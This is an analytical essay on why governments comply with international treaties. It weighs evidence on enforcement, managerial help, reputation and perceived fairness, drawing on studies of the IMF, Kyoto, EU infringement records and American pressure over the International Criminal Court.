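Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can do both. A government may sign because it intends to comply, and then comply in an unexpected crisis because it has signed. It may also remove restrictions early because it is about to sign, in which case some of the change before signing is an effect of the treaty.

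Simmons and Hopkins also found that one of von Stein's variables marked the years after a country signed, so it predicted almost perfectly whether the country had signed. A model with such a variable cannot produce reliable estimates, however much data it has. When they ran her model assuming no hidden factors, the first-year effect rose only from about 10 points to 14. Most of the gap between her results and Simmons's therefore came from other choices, especially how each allowed for the time since a country's last restriction.

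Simmons and Hopkins then paired between 42 and 47 signatories with similar countries that had not signed. The paired countries had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and were alike in most other respects, including openness to foreign capital. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than the countries they were paired with. The margin of error for that difference runs from 4 to 43 points, and the comparison covers only that one year. It also can't rule out hidden differences between the paired countries. Article VIII probably restrained governments for a short time, but the evidence does not show whether the effect was large or lasting.

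Selection can distort the record of international courts even more. Carrubba and Gabel (2013), in *Courts, Compliance, and the Quest for Legitimacy in International Law*, imagine a government that breaks its obligations on 90 occasions out of 100 and would obey a court ruling against it in only 5 of those 90 cases. Potential plaintiffs expect defiance in the other 85 cases and drop 80 of them, so 10 cases go to court. The judges also want to avoid defiance, so they rule for the government in 4 of the 5 cases where it would defy them. The court ends up ruling against the government 6 times, and the government obeys 5 of those rulings. Its compliance rate with rulings against it is therefore 83 percent, even though it broke its obligations on 90 percent of occasions.

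### What hundreds of studies found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to combine all the statistical research on whether treaties work. Steven Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team spent ten years on the project and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect and pooled the 82 of higher quality.

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly did not. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms also tended to do better, and in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman advise policymakers that adding such mechanisms could make other treaties more effective.

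The selection problem also applies to this apparently strong evidence for the enforcement model. States may accept penalties mostly in treaties they already intend to keep, and researchers would then mistake the effect of that intention for the effect of the penalties. Trade treaties also differ from the others in ways besides enforcement. A country that opens its market gets access to other markets in return, while a government that stops torturing prisoners gets nothing similar from its neighbours. The effects of a trade treaty are also easy to measure with customs data, whereas a statistical study would almost certainly miss the effect of a security treaty that prevented one war in fifty years.

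The underlying studies also conflict. Chilton and Posner (2018) report in *Treaties and Human Rights* that early studies mostly found no improvement after countries ratified human rights treaties, while newer studies using other data and methods did. Chilton and Posner suspect that the newer studies mistook long-term trends for effects of the treaties. An average across many groups of treaties can't settle the matter when specialists disagree about even one group.

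Hoffman and colleagues suggest that successful treaties work through socialisation and norms as well as long-term legal mechanisms, according to *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a commentary that draws on the review. Enforcement stands out partly because it is the feature negotiators can most easily change.

### How Canada escaped a penalty by leaving

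Adding a penalty to a treaty does not guarantee that it will be carried out. Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, a news report on the review, describes the Kyoto Protocol as less successful than the trade and finance treaties. Yet Kyoto had a penalty that required a country exceeding its emissions limit for 2008 to 2012 to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 percent. A country 100 million tonnes over its limit would start the next period with 130 million tonnes less to emit. It would also lose the right to sell emission allowances.

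Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but they rose instead. In December 2011 the government gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the commitment period ended, so Canada never faced the penalty for missing its target. Peter Kent, the environment minister, said that staying in would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. He also objected that Kyoto did not limit emissions from the United States or China, the two largest emitters. This was a complaint about fairness, but the government may have already decided to leave because of the cost.

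In the worked game, a state that abandons the agreement loses everything it was earning from cooperation, but a state that leaves a climate treaty still benefits from the others' emissions cuts. Downs points out that this makes it hard to punish violators of any agreement that protects something everyone shares. He suggests linking the agreement to something the others can withhold, such as trade, as the Montreal Protocol's members did.

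A country could also escape Kyoto's penalty by refusing a limit for the next period, because the penalty was a deduction from that limit. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but took no limits for the second period. If they had exceeded their first limits, the members would have had nothing to deduct the excess from.

A penalty that states could not escape might have kept Canada in, but it might also have deterred Canada from ever joining, which is the effect that critics of enforcement worry about. Downs reports data on 21 environmental agreements suggesting that enforcement discourages new members less than these critics think. But the countries most afraid of penalties can usually get them weakened during negotiations, so existing agreements are not a fair test of whether strong penalties keep countries from joining.

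### How the European Union combines help and penalties

A country loses far more by leaving the European Union (EU) than by leaving Kyoto, because it gives up its place in a huge common market. Britain left in 2020, but most members would not consider leaving over a single rule. The EU can therefore use penalties that would drive states out of a looser organisation. In *Paths to Compliance*, Tallberg (2002) studied how the EU combines these penalties with the managerial tools, an arrangement he calls a "management-enforcement ladder".

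The first steps are managerial. The European Commission, the EU's executive, offers money to help with adjustment, gives new members extra time, and publishes guidance on unclear rules. If it suspects a violation, it starts with informal talks, which settle the cases that arose from a misunderstanding. Then it sends formal warnings, and if these fail it takes the government to the European Court of Justice. Since 1993 the court has been able to fine a government that ignores its judgment. Most governments back down much earlier, and only 11 percent of the proceedings opened between 1978 and 2000 reached the court.

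Tallberg's main evidence that the steps strengthen each other is a comparison of compliance before and after fines were introduced. Until 1993 the Commission could respond to an ignored judgment only by starting a new case, and the number of ignored judgments kept growing. Between 1997 and 2000 it proposed fines of 6,000 to 264,000 euros a day in 21 cases. The court had to impose only one of them, on Greece, over a waste dump in Crete. Another case ended when France obeyed a judgment that was eleven years old. Other things changed in the EU during the 1990s, but without the fines it is hard to explain why governments suddenly carried out judgments they had ignored for years.

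The causes of violations were also mixed. EU rules on air pollution followed the German approach, so Germany had no trouble with them. Spanish authorities refused to implement them because upgrading the country's system would have been expensive, and explaining the rules again would not have helped. Finland's problem was that its self-governing Åland Islands were slow to pass the necessary laws and the central government could not pass them on the islands' behalf, so a larger fine might not have helped much. Once Finland found a way to deal with this, the number of proceedings against it fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999.

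Tallberg finds a similar pattern when he compares the EU with the WTO, where the winner of a dispute may retaliate only in proportion to its loss. When the EU lost a case over its ban on hormone-treated beef, it accepted the retaliation and kept the ban. This is the weakness that Downs and colleagues saw in proportionate punishment, because a rich member can accept the penalty and keep breaking the rule.

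Tallberg doubts that other organisations could copy the EU's enforcement system. EU member states hardly ever sue one another, because suing is expensive and invites retaliation. The system works because an independent Commission brings the cases, and because citizens and companies can enforce EU law in their national courts. He thinks most governments would not give up that much control in most areas.

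Even the EU's fines partly depended on consent. Carrubba and Gabel pointed out in 2013 that a government still had to choose to pay. When Poland refused to pay a fine over its Turów coal mine, the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funding in 2022. It could do so because Poland was due to receive far more from the EU than it owed.

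## How beliefs about fairness reach a government's decision

The Commission could take Poland's money whether or not anyone in Warsaw thought the ruling was fair, but few other international bodies can do that. Where nobody can force a government to comply, a rule's fairness can matter only through people who have an opinion about the rule and some power over the decision. A ministry lawyer, a judge, a campaigner and a voter can each think a treaty is fair, but they influence the government in quite different ways.

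### Officials and lawyers who absorb a rule

Koh criticized both Franck and the Chayeses for leaving this step out. In *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), a review of Franck's book on fairness and the Chayeses' *The New Sovereignty*, he accepted that fair rules and sustained argument both help compliance. But he objected that the Chayeses did not explain why a government that loses an argument abroad would change its practice at home.

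In Koh's own account, a government comes to follow an international rule through interaction, interpretation and internalization. Someone, perhaps another government, an advocacy group or a legislator, challenges what the government is doing. The challenge forces both sides to say what the rule means in that case. If the challenger's interpretation wins, it becomes part of the government's laws, manuals and habits, and officials then follow it without reconsidering it each time. This usually takes many rounds.

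One of his examples is the ABM Treaty. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed tests of space-based defences that used new technologies such as lasers, although the US government had generally read it as banning them. Allied governments, former negotiators and senators objected. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, reviewed the record and concluded in 1987 that the Senate had approved the treaty on the understanding that it banned such tests. Congress then refused to fund tests that this reading prohibited, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to it.

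This case shows fairly clearly how a challenge can change what a government does, but it is weaker evidence that beliefs about fairness have that effect. Nunn did complain about procedure, since he thought a president could not rewrite a treaty the Senate had approved. But his objection concerned the American constitution, and many of his allies disliked the missile shield anyway. The restraint also lasted only as long as the treaty, which the United States left in June 2002 after giving the required six months' notice in December 2001.

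Officials who have absorbed a rule can also be overruled. In January 2002 William Taft, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners of war, applied to the war in Afghanistan. Justice Department lawyers disagreed, and President Bush mostly sided with them. Later that year the Justice Department defined torture so narrowly that interrogators could use waterboarding. Government lawyers can therefore excuse violations as well as help prevent them, and Koh's account describes how a rule gets into a government better than it predicts when it will.

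### Courts and organised groups that use a treaty

People outside the government can use a treaty too. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons argued that ratifying a treaty puts an issue on the government's agenda, gives people a legal text to cite in court, and shows them that they have a claim worth organising around. Citing the treaty in court can work because a government may obey its own supreme court even if it would ignore a UN committee.

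Japan signed the UN convention on discrimination against women in 1980 and had to bring its laws into line before ratifying it. The convention gave women's groups a deadline and a stronger argument to press for what they already wanted, an equal employment law. Parliament passed one in May 1985, about a month before ratification. It was weak, since it asked employers only to "endeavour" to treat women equally in hiring and promotion. Campaigners kept citing the convention, and a 1997 revision prohibited discrimination in both.

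Courts also eventually dealt with the American interrogation programme. In 2006 the US Supreme Court ruled that the minimum protections of the Geneva Conventions covered al-Qaeda prisoners, which undid part of the decision that Taft had opposed. Poland had let the CIA use a secret prison on its territory, and *Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt, 2025) describes how the European Court of Human Rights found that Poland had violated the European Convention and ordered it to compensate the victims. The United States does not belong to that court and faced few consequences of this kind.

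None of this requires anyone to think the treaty is fair. A plaintiff wants to win, and a judge may apply a treaty only because domestic law requires it. Fairness probably has a small effect, because a judge who thinks outsiders imposed a treaty can read it narrowly. Lawsuits also require people at home who gain from the rule. Prisoners and female employees have a strong reason to sue, but hardly anyone has that kind of personal stake in a limit on missile tests.

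### Voters who punish violations

To hold a government to a treaty, voters have to learn about a violation, disapprove of it, and care enough to change their vote or protest. The leader also has to expect that reaction. Most research covers disapproval. Researchers ask people about a policy and tell a randomly chosen group of them that it would break international law.

*Preferences and Compliance with International Law*, by Chilton and Linos, reviews studies of how international law affects public opinion. In one experiment by Geoffrey Wallace, Americans who learned that torture would violate their country's commitments were about 6 percent less likely to support it. Across several American studies, arguments from international law or norms moved opinion towards compliance by 4 to 20 percentage points. Several found large shifts among Republicans, which surprised scholars who saw international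 law as a Democratic cause. Indians and Australians responded much as Americans did in one study, but research in Israel and Turkey, where international law is highly politicised, suggests that people there respond differently.

It is much less clear that these shifts change policy. Chilton and Linos point out that voters may not care enough about the issue for politicians to feel bound by their views. But the experiments may understate the effect of law, since most people in the comparison group have already heard that torture is illegal.

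A bigger problem for Franck's theory is that people in these studies learn that a rule is law, but hardly ever that it is fair. They might respond because they respect legal obligations, or because they dislike their country differing from others. *Public Preferences for International Law* separates these motives in Japan by randomly giving people information about legal obligations and about common practice on four domestic policies. The information about legal obligations had the stronger effect. That fits Franck's idea that law has some pull of its own, but it doesn't show whether a fairer procedure would strengthen that pull.

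### Reputation as an explanation without fairness

Andrew Guzman, a law professor, explains compliance without relying on any of these beliefs. In *How International Law Works* (2008), he argues that governments keep agreements partly because others would retaliate or stop complying if they didn't, and partly to protect their reputation. A government with a record of keeping promises can get more in return for future promises.

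An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose other states think a government is equally likely to be reliable or opportunistic. A reliable government keeps 90 percent of its promises under pressure, and an opportunistic one keeps 50 percent. Before they see it act, these states think there is a 70 percent chance that it will keep its next promise under pressure.

The government then breaks a promise. An opportunistic government is five times as likely to do this as a reliable one, so the chance that this government is reliable drops from one in two to one in six. The others now see about a 57 percent chance that it will keep its next promise. If a kept promise is worth $100 million to a trading partner and a broken one is worth nothing, the partner would have paid up to $70 million for the government's promise before the breach, and up to about $57 million afterwards. The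 government loses up to $13 million on every similar deal until it has rebuilt its record.

Nobody in this example has any view about fairness, but fairness can still matter through how observers judge a breach. If a rule is so lopsided that a reliable government would break it just as often as an opportunistic one, observers learn nothing from a breach about which kind of government broke it. Morse and Pratt cite research suggesting that a government may even improve its reputation by breaking a law that others see as illegitimate. A fair procedure could therefore lead even governments that care only about their reputation to comply, because they would have less of an excuse for violating the rule.

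The two explanations differ most over secret violations. Officials who have absorbed a rule should obey it even in secret, while a government that cares only about its reputation has no reason to. The American interrogation programme fits Guzman's account better, because the Bush administration seems to have worried a good deal about getting caught. It ran the programme in secret prisons, and when the story came out, it defended its image and avoided openly rejecting the law. Guzman's account also has gaps. Governments may have separate reputations in trade and in arms control, and a leader who expects to lose office next year may not care much about the terms of later deals.

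### What is left in authoritarian states

In an authoritarian state, some of these routes barely exist. Simmons found that human rights treaties made the most difference in countries that were partly democratic or in transition. People in settled democracies had less need of the treaties, while people in stable autocracies had plenty of reasons to sue or organise but little chance of succeeding.

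Officials still matter in China. When the country joined the WTO in 2001, its ministries reviewed more than 2,300 national laws and regulations, by the government's own count, and local governments reviewed some 190,000 more. This was internalization on a large scale, but the leadership had already decided that it wanted access to foreign markets, so the officials were carrying out a decision rather than restraining anyone. Doing what Taft did would be much riskier for a Chinese lawyer.

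An authoritarian leader also depends on the support of a group that political scientists call the "selectorate", who may be generals, party officials or rich families. Chilton and Linos suggest that international obligations might change the selectorate's opinions, as they change voters' opinions elsewhere. This is plausible, but surveys of ordinary citizens don't test it.

Fairness may also mean something different to authoritarian governments. Bae (2026), in *Authoritarian States and the Architecture of Global Governance*, compared governments' speeches at the UN and found that authoritarian ones invoke sovereignty more often and tie it more closely to non-interference and control of territory. One government could therefore see an inspection as impartial while another sees it as interference. Bae also ran experiments in the Philippines and Australia and found that people still saw international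 law as legitimate when only authoritarian states endorsed it. This is mildly encouraging for agreements that include such states, but both countries hold competitive elections, and the experiments don't show how people in China or Saudi Arabia would respond.

Reputation is probably the mechanism that applies to the widest range of governments, since a trading partner can offer a dictator worse terms whatever the dictator's subjects think. But a government that controls its press can more easily hide violations that would otherwise damage its reputation.

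### Whether fair procedures raise confidence in international organisations

Most of these routes start with someone's opinion of an institution, so it matters whether information about procedures changes that opinion. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested this in an online survey that YouGov ran in late 2016 with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Participants rated their confidence in the UN on military conflicts, the UN on climate change, and the IMF, from 0 to 10. Before each rating, most of them read one randomly chosen favourable sentence about the organisation, while a control group read nothing.

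| What respondents read about the organisation | Rise in confidence (0 to 10 scale) |
|---|---|
| Its actions strengthen democracy in affected countries | 0.53 |
| It responds on time | 0.46 |
| It holds its meetings in public | 0.43 |
| Its actions benefit everyone equally | 0.38 |
| Its actions are effective | 0.37 |
| All countries have an equal say | 0.26 |

Every sentence raised confidence, so procedures and results both seem to matter, but the effects are small. The sentence about an equal say for all countries, which is the closest match to Franck's and Tyler's idea of a fair procedure, had the smallest effect. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so the exact order means little. When the researchers analysed each organisation separately, the sentence about an equal say had no statistically significant effect on confidence in any of them, and none of the six sentences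 had a significant effect on confidence in the UN's work on climate change.

The sentence about an equal say is also false for the IMF, where votes depend largely on money, and for the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The researchers deliberately used hypothetical descriptions to keep them similar in strength. Respondents who knew how these bodies work may not have believed the one about an equal say, which could explain its weak effect.

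Dellmuth and colleagues think the real effects are larger, because people hear about institutions repeatedly and react more strongly to bad news than to good. The real effects could also be smaller, because people rated the organisation moments after reading about it, and the effect might have faded within a week. Confidence is also a loose measure of belief in legitimacy, because a person can have confidence in the IMF's economists without thinking that governments ought to obey them.

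*Communication about Procedure and Performance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg 2023) added a round on regional organisations. Germans read about the EU, Filipinos about the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, South Africans about the African Union, and Americans about the North American trade agreement. The average effects were now between 0.24 and 0.42. None was significant for the regional bodies, though respondents from only one country rated each of them. The messages worked best in the United States. Better-educated people and those who often talked about politics reacted no differently from others. This was the same survey with one more round, so it is not independent confirmation.

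These experiments told people about fair procedures. In *At What Cost?*, Brutger and Clark (2021) did something closer to the reverse by reminding some Americans how much power their country has. In July 2020 they surveyed roughly 1,875 adults about either the UN or the World Bank. One group read about American influence, which in the UN version meant the Security Council veto. Another read about how much the United States pays, and a control group read only about the organisation's goals.

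Reading about American influence made liberals think the organisation was less fair and conservatives think it was fairer. On a five-point scale, the estimates imply a drop of about 0.4 for the most liberal respondents and a rise of about 0.4 for the most conservative. Conservatives who read about this influence also saw the organisation as more legitimate and were more willing to fund it. So not everyone thinks a procedure that favours one country is unfair. Many people in the favoured country seem to judge it by whether their own side has enough say.

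That makes it harder to design a procedure that all sides will accept as fair. It also suggests that Americans are an unusual group to study on their own, because people in weaker states have no national veto to reassure them. A 2011 study by Tana Johnson, which Dellmuth and colleagues cite, found that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say.

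### From opinions to actions

All of these studies measured what people said, but *The Financial Consequences of International Organization Legitimacy*, by Jiseon Chang, Mirko Heinzel and Daniel Nielson, measured something people did. Around the end of 2022, the three researchers showed Facebook advertisements to 20.8 million people in Brazil, Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom. The advertisements asked for donations to UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, or to the charity Save the Children.

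Facebook randomly varied the text. A plain version read only "Donate to children in need". The message about procedure named the organisation and called it transparent and independently evaluated. Other versions praised its record of delivering food or described its mission. The researchers counted how many people clicked through to the donation page. They did not see who gave money, but they cite a German study in which clicks predicted the number of donors fairly well and the amounts given rather badly.

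About 16 in every 10,000 people clicked, or 33,474 in total. No message about legitimacy did significantly better than the plain appeal in any country. The message about procedure did significantly worse in four of the ten comparisons. In Brazil, for example, the plain appeal for UNICEF drew about 15 clicks per 10,000 people, compared with about 11 for the message about procedure.

Chang and colleagues conclude that findings from opinion surveys do not necessarily carry over to behaviour. That seems right, but the plain appeal was an awkward comparison because it put needy children first and never mentioned an organisation. The other versions may have done worse because they mentioned an institution. Comparing the message about procedure with the one about the mission is fairer, since both named the organisation. The message about procedure did worse than the one about the mission for UNICEF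 in Brazil and Egypt, better for Save the Children in Britain, and about the same in the other seven comparisons. The advertisements also came from a page called "Assistance Activities Project", which few people would have had reason to trust.

A sentence about fair procedures can raise people's confidence by a quarter to half a point out of ten, but there is no good evidence yet that it leads them to act. Giving to UNICEF is also different from obeying a rule. A better test would look at behaviour closer to compliance, such as whether people write to a legislator about a treaty violation after learning how the treaty was made.

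### Whether double standards weaken support for a rule

Consistency is part of procedural fairness, and the most common complaint about international law is probably that powerful states escape it. The Munich Security Brief *Standard Deviation* (2024) warns that cynicism about universal principles will grow if Western governments ignore accusations of hypocrisy. If so, learning that a rule is applied selectively should make people less willing to enforce it against others, and perhaps less willing to obey it themselves.

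There is decent evidence on enforcement. Chow and Levin (2024), in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*, studied what happens when a government answers American criticism by pointing to American misdeeds. In their survey experiments, these replies lowered Americans' approval of their government's position and their support for punishing the other country. The effect was larger when the American misdeed was recent and similar to the one being criticized. Which country made the reply mattered little, and American responses often failed to undo the effect.

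Attacks on the rule itself seem to work less well. Morse and Pratt asked about 2,800 Americans in 2024 to imagine a foreign government that had reportedly invaded its neighbour or jailed its opponents. Depending on the version, the government declined to comment, denied the act, called the law obsolete, or argued that special circumstances justified its actions. In the invasion story, it denied involvement by blaming separatists, or justified the attack as defence against a country that harboured terrorists.

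Denials reduced support for punishment by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and pleas of special circumstances by about a third. Calling the law obsolete had no significant effect. A statement from a UN expert body cancelled out the effect of the denials but only partly offset that of the pleas. Some respondents also read that critics had accused the UN of bias, which did not significantly reduce the statement's effect. But the accusation was a single vague sentence, so this is a weak test of what years of visible double standards might do.

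Morse and Pratt found a similar pattern among 285 foreign policy and defence officials from nine countries. Their evidence is useful because officials are closer to the decision. However, more than half of the officials were American, and only 2 percent of the people contacted took part.

The public may be more even-handed than people who complain about double standards assume. *We Only Care What You Do, Not Who You Are* reports two American experiments that varied a foreign government's human rights record and whether it was a US ally. Abuses affected support for war against the government almost equally whether or not it was an ally. If voters treat allies and other countries alike, much of the double standard must come from governments.

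None of these experiments tested whether people think their own government should still obey a rule after learning that others break it without consequences. This question matters most for voluntary compliance, and there is little evidence on it. Most respondents were also American, but resentment of double standards is likely to be strongest in countries that rarely get to make the exceptions.

The case of Admiral Karl Dönitz suggests that selective enforcement can weaken the punishment for breaking a rule while the rule stays in force. At the Nuremberg trials after the Second World War, prosecutors charged Dönitz over Germany's submarine warfare. His lawyer obtained written answers from Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, confirming that American submarines had also sunk merchant ships without warning. The judges still held that Dönitz had broken the law of submarine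 warfare, but they based his ten-year sentence only on his other crimes.

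## What records of treaty violations show about legitimacy

Survey experiments show how people react to a broken rule. To find out whether governments are less likely to break rules they see as legitimate, researchers need records of what governments did, ideally for many countries under the same rules. Such records are rare because governments hide violations and few organisations look for them systematically. The EU is the main exception.

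### How the EU counts violations

Börzel's *Why Noncompliance* (2021) analysed 13,367 cases from 1978 to 2017 in which the European Commission formally accused a member state of breaking EU law. The data came from the Commission's internal records. In 2000 Börzel told Commission officials that the totals in their annual reports did not match the individual cases in the annexes. They worried that her own hand-coded count would damage the credibility of the published figures, so they offered her the internal records if she agreed not to use her count.

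The count includes each case in which the Commission sent a "reasoned opinion", the last formal warning before it can go to court. The Commission took about 30 percent of these cases to the EU's court, which ruled on 2,304 of them and found against the member state 92 percent of the time. So most of these accusations seem to have been sound, although the Commission presumably goes to court mainly when it expects to win.

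Börzel also estimated how many chances members had to disobey, by multiplying the number of EU laws in force by the number of members. In 1994, the worst year, the Commission sent about 5.5 reasoned opinions for every thousand of these chances. By 2012 it sent fewer than one. (Her text says "per ten", but that would mean more than 7,000 cases in 1978 alone, so the figures must be per thousand.)

These low rates seem to support Henkin, but they include only violations that the Commission found and chose to pursue. Hartlapp and Falkner (2008) warn of pitfalls in using official statistics like these to measure compliance. The Netherlands, for example, has one of the better records in Börzel's data, yet Koenig and Luetgert (2009) cite a finding that it was late in putting 58 percent of the directives adopted between 1995 and 1998 into national law. (A directive is an EU law that sets a goal and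 leaves each member to write its own legislation.) Researchers can still use the count to compare countries if the Commission treats them all alike.

### Three theories turned into numbers

*Obstinate and Inefficient* (Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) tested the enforcement, managerial and legitimacy explanations against one another, using an earlier version of the data with more than 6,300 violations. A working paper version, *Recalcitrance, Inefficiency, and Support for European Integration* (Borzel, Dudziak and colleagues, 2007), found that a combination of the enforcement and managerial explanations best explained the violations. Powerful members broke the most rules, and small countries with efficient civil services broke the fewest.

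The book repeats the test for the fifteen countries that had joined by 1995, with data from 1979 to 2012.

| Theory | What Börzel measured | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | How often a member's votes can decide the outcome in the Council of Ministers | More power, more violations | More violations |
| Management | Income per person | More income, fewer violations | No clear effect |
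| Management | Ratings of the civil service | Better civil service, fewer violations | Fewer violations |
| Legitimacy | Share of the public calling EU membership "a bad thing" | More opposition, more violations | Fewer violations |

The result in the last row is the opposite of what legitimacy theory predicts. If the survey figures are in percentage points, as they appear to be, a country with ten points more opposition to membership received about 18 percent fewer reasoned opinions than an otherwise similar one. Opposition was highest in Britain, Sweden, Finland and Denmark, which all had good compliance records. Italy had the worst record, although few Italians opposed membership. Italy, Greece, Portugal, Belgium and France together accounted for about half of all cases.

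Power and administration explain much of this. Britain and Italy had similar voting power, but Britain had a far more efficient civil service. Greece and Portugal had little power to resist the Commission, but their administrations struggled to carry out the rules.

Legitimacy theory also predicts that countries with more respect for the EU will correct violations sooner. *Opinions, Referrals, and Judgments* (Börzel, Hofmann and Panke 2009) followed cases against the twelve oldest members through each stage. Italy, France, Belgium and Greece received 49 percent of the reasoned opinions between 1986 and 1999, but accounted for 67 percent of the cases in which a country had failed to carry out a court judgment. None of the four had a public particularly hostile to the EU. Neither did Portugal, but it settled its cases in 1.1 years on average, compared with 2.1 for Italy. The paper concludes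 that power lets a government sit out a long case, and Portugal had little power.

The book's statistics are less precise than they look, because the 440 yearly observations come from only fifteen countries, whose civil services and public attitudes change slowly. The analysis also compares countries with one another, so it cannot show that a country complied more when its own public turned against the EU. Börzel found no figures on general respect for law that covered all the members for thirty years, and where figures exist, they correlate closely with the quality of the civil service. So some of the effect that she credits to efficient administration could come from a belief that laws ought to be obeyed, which is close to what Hurd means by legitimacy.

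### Why sceptical countries might comply well

Börzel attributes the surprising result to bargaining before a law passes. A government with a hostile public can tell the other members that its voters would never accept a demanding law. If the others soften the law, the government has less to change at home and less reason to break it.

Her example is the directive on environmental impact assessment, which requires authorities to study how certain projects would affect the environment. Over more than forty meetings, Britain won a series of amendments, including a shorter list of projects that needed an assessment. Germany had a friendlier public and won no concessions that reduced the changes it had to make. It finished changing its laws only in 2001, fourteen years after the directive took effect and after the Commission had gone to court twice.

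The case shows that bargaining can make compliance easier, but not that public hostility helped Britain bargain. According to Börzel, the British government worried that the directive would give courts more power over public authorities. Britain had also carried out voluntary assessments since the 1970s, so it had less to change than Germany anyway.

Other countries fit the explanation poorly. Austrians were almost as sceptical as the British, but Austria's record was only average. Among the countries that joined in 2004 and 2007, those with more supportive publics complied better. In *Why Noncompliance?*, a review of the book, Finke also finds it surprising that public hostility should matter while governments negotiate a law but not later, when the public has to live with it.

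Britain also stayed out of the euro and the Schengen area of open borders. This created a selection effect within a single organisation, because Britain could not break many of the rules that caused trouble for other members.

Alternatively, the Commission may be lenient with sceptical countries because it fears making their publics more hostile. That would produce the same pattern even if those countries broke just as many rules as others. In 2007 Börzel asked legal experts at the fifteen governments' offices in Brussels whether the figures favoured anyone. Fourteen replied, and more than two thirds of them saw no systematic bias. The countries they named as best and worst at complying were also much the same as in the official figures. This is some evidence against such favouritism, but the experts may have formed their impressions partly from those figures.

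### Whether support for the EU is the right thing to measure

A defender of legitimacy theory could say that Börzel measured the wrong belief. A Dane might wish Denmark had never joined the EU and still think that, as a member, it ought to follow the rules. An Italian might like the EU without having any opinion on its waste water rules. The officials who carry out a directive may also see it differently from the public.

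The EU results seem to count against the idea that popular institutions automatically get more compliance. They are much weaker evidence about Franck's theory, which concerns how states perceive particular rules.

Thomson, Torenvlied and Arregui (2007), in *The paradox of compliance*, came closer by looking at individual directives. They compared what each government had wanted during the negotiations with what the directive required, and measured how much discretion it left governments. Violations were more likely when a government disagreed with a directive that gave it little discretion. With more discretion, governments tended to take longer to put the directive into national law. Unlike Börzel, they found no evidence that lasting differences between countries mattered.

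So a government's view of a particular rule can predict compliance when its country's general attitude to the EU does not. But a government can disagree with a directive, for example because it dislikes the cost, without thinking it unfair.

The result also fits poorly with the theory's claim that fair procedures make governments accept rules they dislike. Every government had taken part in negotiating these directives, yet those that disliked a directive were still more likely to violate it. However, Thomson and his colleagues did not compare directives made by fairer and less fair procedures, so there might have been even more violations if the procedure had been less fair.

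### Whether having a say made a difference

One indirect test of procedural fairness in the EU record is whether governments comply less with laws they voted against or abstained on. Börzel reports that some studies found more violations in these cases, some found fewer, and others found no significant difference. The laboratory evidence on the outvoted students at Brown University is similarly inconclusive.

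Börzel found that countries whose parliaments had a larger role in putting EU directives into national law had more violations, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people accept rules more readily after taking part in making them. Directives that the Commission adopted by itself, usually technical updates, caused fewer problems than directives that governments and the European Parliament had to approve. Finke concludes that the EU faces a trade-off between compliance and democracy.

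That conclusion may be too pessimistic. Parliaments tend to get involved when a law is already controversial, so the controversy may cause the violations, rather than the parliamentary debates. Parliamentary approval also takes time, and a missed deadline counts as a violation.

The results for regional governments fit better with the idea that people keep rules they had a say in. Countries with powerful regions had fewer violations, although regions have many opportunities to obstruct EU law. Börzel suggests that this is partly because regions in federal countries such as Germany and Belgium help negotiate laws that affect their powers. However, Belgium, the most decentralised member, has one of the worst records.

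To join the EU, the countries that became members in the 2000s had to adopt about 80,000 pages of law that they had played no part in writing. Most have complied better than the older members that wrote the rules, which suggests that having a say isn't essential to compliance.

Some researchers suspected that the new members had passed the laws and then ignored them. A study of 24 directives in four policy areas found that new members did this more often than old members only in social policy. Börzel attributes the new members' compliance to the preparations for joining. The EU gave the candidates money and expert help, and made membership depend on their progress. The candidates set up special offices to handle EU law, and these offices often worked much better than the rest of the civil service. A large reward and practical help can apparently make up for having no say in the rules. However,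 these countries chose to join, so they may have seen the rules as part of a fair bargain.

### Governments that kept a promise under American pressure

Most violations in the EU record concern fairly routine legislation, and states often gain little by breaking it. In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007), the political scientist Judith Kelley studied a case where keeping a commitment could be expensive. The United States had asked governments to work around the International Criminal Court, and she looked at how they responded.

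The International Criminal Court began work in 2002 and tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States had not joined and feared that the court would prosecute its soldiers, so it asked other governments to promise never to surrender Americans to the court. An American law threatened to cut off military aid to many court members that refused.

The selection effect is less of a problem here than in most studies. Many governments had joined the court before the United States made its request, without knowing that their commitment would be tested in this way.

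About a hundred governments eventually signed, and more than fifty publicly refused. Kelley found that governments refused partly because they valued both the court and keeping their word. Court members were less likely to sign than other countries, and members with a stronger rule of law at home were more likely to refuse.

This is some of the better evidence that a sense of obligation can withstand pressure, but it has limits. Many of the countries with a strong rule of law were European. The American law exempted NATO members from the aid cut, and the EU discouraged its members and candidates from signing the American text. Refusals by countries such as Kenya, South Africa and Costa Rica are stronger evidence because they put American aid at risk. Dozens of court members did sign, though some may have thought this was legal, since the United States argued that the court's own treaty allowed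 such agreements.

Kelley's result also supports Franck's account of adherence, which covers the higher rule that treaties bind, more than it supports the rest of his theory. A government that refuses because it takes promises seriously is following that rule, and it can do so without thinking that the court's procedures are fair.

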